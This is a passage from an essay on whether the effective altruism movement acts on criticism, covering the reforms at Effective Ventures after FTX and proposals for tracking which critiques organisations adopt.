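Some effective altruists reply that the money belongs to the donors, so the community has no right to vote on how to spend it. This objection applies to only one of Cremer's proposals. Donors can keep full control of their money while the organisations they fund protect whistleblowers and disclose conflicts of interest.

Others say that the movement is unusually open. One Forum user had found people in charities and universities much quicker to take offence. Few movements seem to pay their critics, or would give someone $1,000 for attacking the competition he had entered. But being more open than other charities is a low standard for a movement that wants to guide decisions about human survival. Another reader thought that critics of capitalism, for instance, might get little attention because their arguments were weak, not because they were deep.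 That may be true, but nobody can tell without looking at particular arguments.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander suggested in 2022 that effective altruists were, if anything, too fond of sweeping criticism, because they could listen to a speech about their movement's blindness, feel pleasantly humble, and carry on as before. A specific claim that a named programme doesn't work is more useful because people can check it and someone will have to defend the programme. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who won a second prize in the 2022 contest, described a related habit he called "EA judo". When a critic shows that the movement is doing harm, its members reply that avoiding harm is exactly what effective altruism recommends.

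Alexander thought the movement loved deep criticism, while *Doing EA Better* held that the movement resisted it. Cremer's experience suggests that both could be right, because people may enjoy hearing deep criticism and still resist acting on it. Her proposed reforms also meet Alexander's standard better than most structural criticism does, because they are specific and two of them have deadlines.

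### What changed after 2022

In 2023 Julia Wise of the community-health team led a small project on reform with Ozzie Gooen and Sam Donald. They interviewed about 20 people in six countries and read nearly every recent Forum post on the subject. In *Project on organizational reforms in EA* (2023), they report that the work took about two person-months and produced few clear recommendations, because thoughtful people often disagreed about whether a change would help or do harm. They regretted initially calling it a "taskforce", which made it sound more official than it was. According to *2023 project on reforms in EA*, the project's results included advice for boards and grantmakers and a guide to raising concerns.

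| Reform | What happened |
|---|---|
| Protection for whistleblowers | Effective Ventures revised its policy |
| Reporting conflicts of interest | Effective Ventures made it a formal duty for board members and chief executives |
| Background checks on large donors | Effective Ventures introduced a formal process |
| More varied funders | Wise and colleagues favoured this but thought it hard to achieve |
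| Collective funding decisions | Forum users voted on how to divide a small donated fund in 2023 |
| Full public inquiry into links with FTX | Wise and colleagues knew of nobody carrying one out in November 2023 |

The changes at Effective Ventures are the most substantial. By October 2024 every member of both boards had left since the collapse, and the new selection criteria put more weight on operational experience. But turnover is an ambiguous sign of reform. Kagan left because she disagreed with the leadership, so her departure was a protest and should not be counted as an improvement. Robinson acknowledges that such disagreements were among the reasons people left.

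Effective Ventures also decided to close and turn its projects into independent organisations. Several had left by October 2024. A scandal at one should do less harm to the others, and each can have a board that knows its work. The separation addresses legal risk more than concentrated power, since independent organisations can still depend on the same funder. Open Philanthropy's more recent work for other donors could make the movement less dependent on one fortune, though it would still depend on one group of grantmakers.

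The 2023 vote resembled Cremer's experiments with small pots of money, though it did not extend to the large foundations' decisions. Her five-year targets for collective funding and for halving dependence on the movement's funders are due in early 2027. Each organisation could report its progress on the second target as a single percentage.

### How to tell whether criticism has been absorbed

Counting contests, prizes or comments would not show whether anyone acted on the criticism. GiveWell's record of 100 suggestions is a better start. Organisations could publish similar records of which suggestions they accepted, which decision each of these affected, and why they rejected the rest. A year later, an outsider could check how many of the promised changes had happened. The panel in the 2022 contest tried something similar with a private critique by Nuño Sempere. It encouraged him to report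 within 12 months on how the organisation he criticised had responded, or to publish the critique if the organisation had not addressed its main claims. Organisations should not aim for a high acceptance rate, because they could reach it by inviting only easy suggestions.

For disagreements about forecasts, judges could write down their estimates before reading the entries and publish any change. If a judge's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe fell from 10% to 8%, readers would know the contest had made some difference. A judge whose estimate didn't change could explain which argument came closest to changing it.

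Nielsen thought it would be amusing to have a second panel of judges who strongly opposed effective altruism. It would also be a good test of the original judging. If the hostile panel chose its own best 31 of the 341 entries, about three would match the official winners by chance (31 × 31 ÷ 341 ≈ 2.8). An overlap of 15 would suggest that the original judges had recognised criticism that outsiders also found strong. An overlap of three or four would suggest that the panels disagreed widely about what makes a good critique, and the entries that only the hostile panel chose would deserve another look.

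The hardest test of how effective altruism handles criticism is whether a warning about a powerful person reaches someone who can act on it. After the movement's next serious failure, an outside reviewer could search for everyone who had warned of it, including in private messages and rejected grant applications, and find out who read each warning and what they did. This would be unfair without a comparison, since any large movement produces warnings that turn out to be wrong. The reviewer should also sample warnings about people and projects that later proved sound, and check whether anyone investigated these mistaken warnings more carefully than the correct ones.
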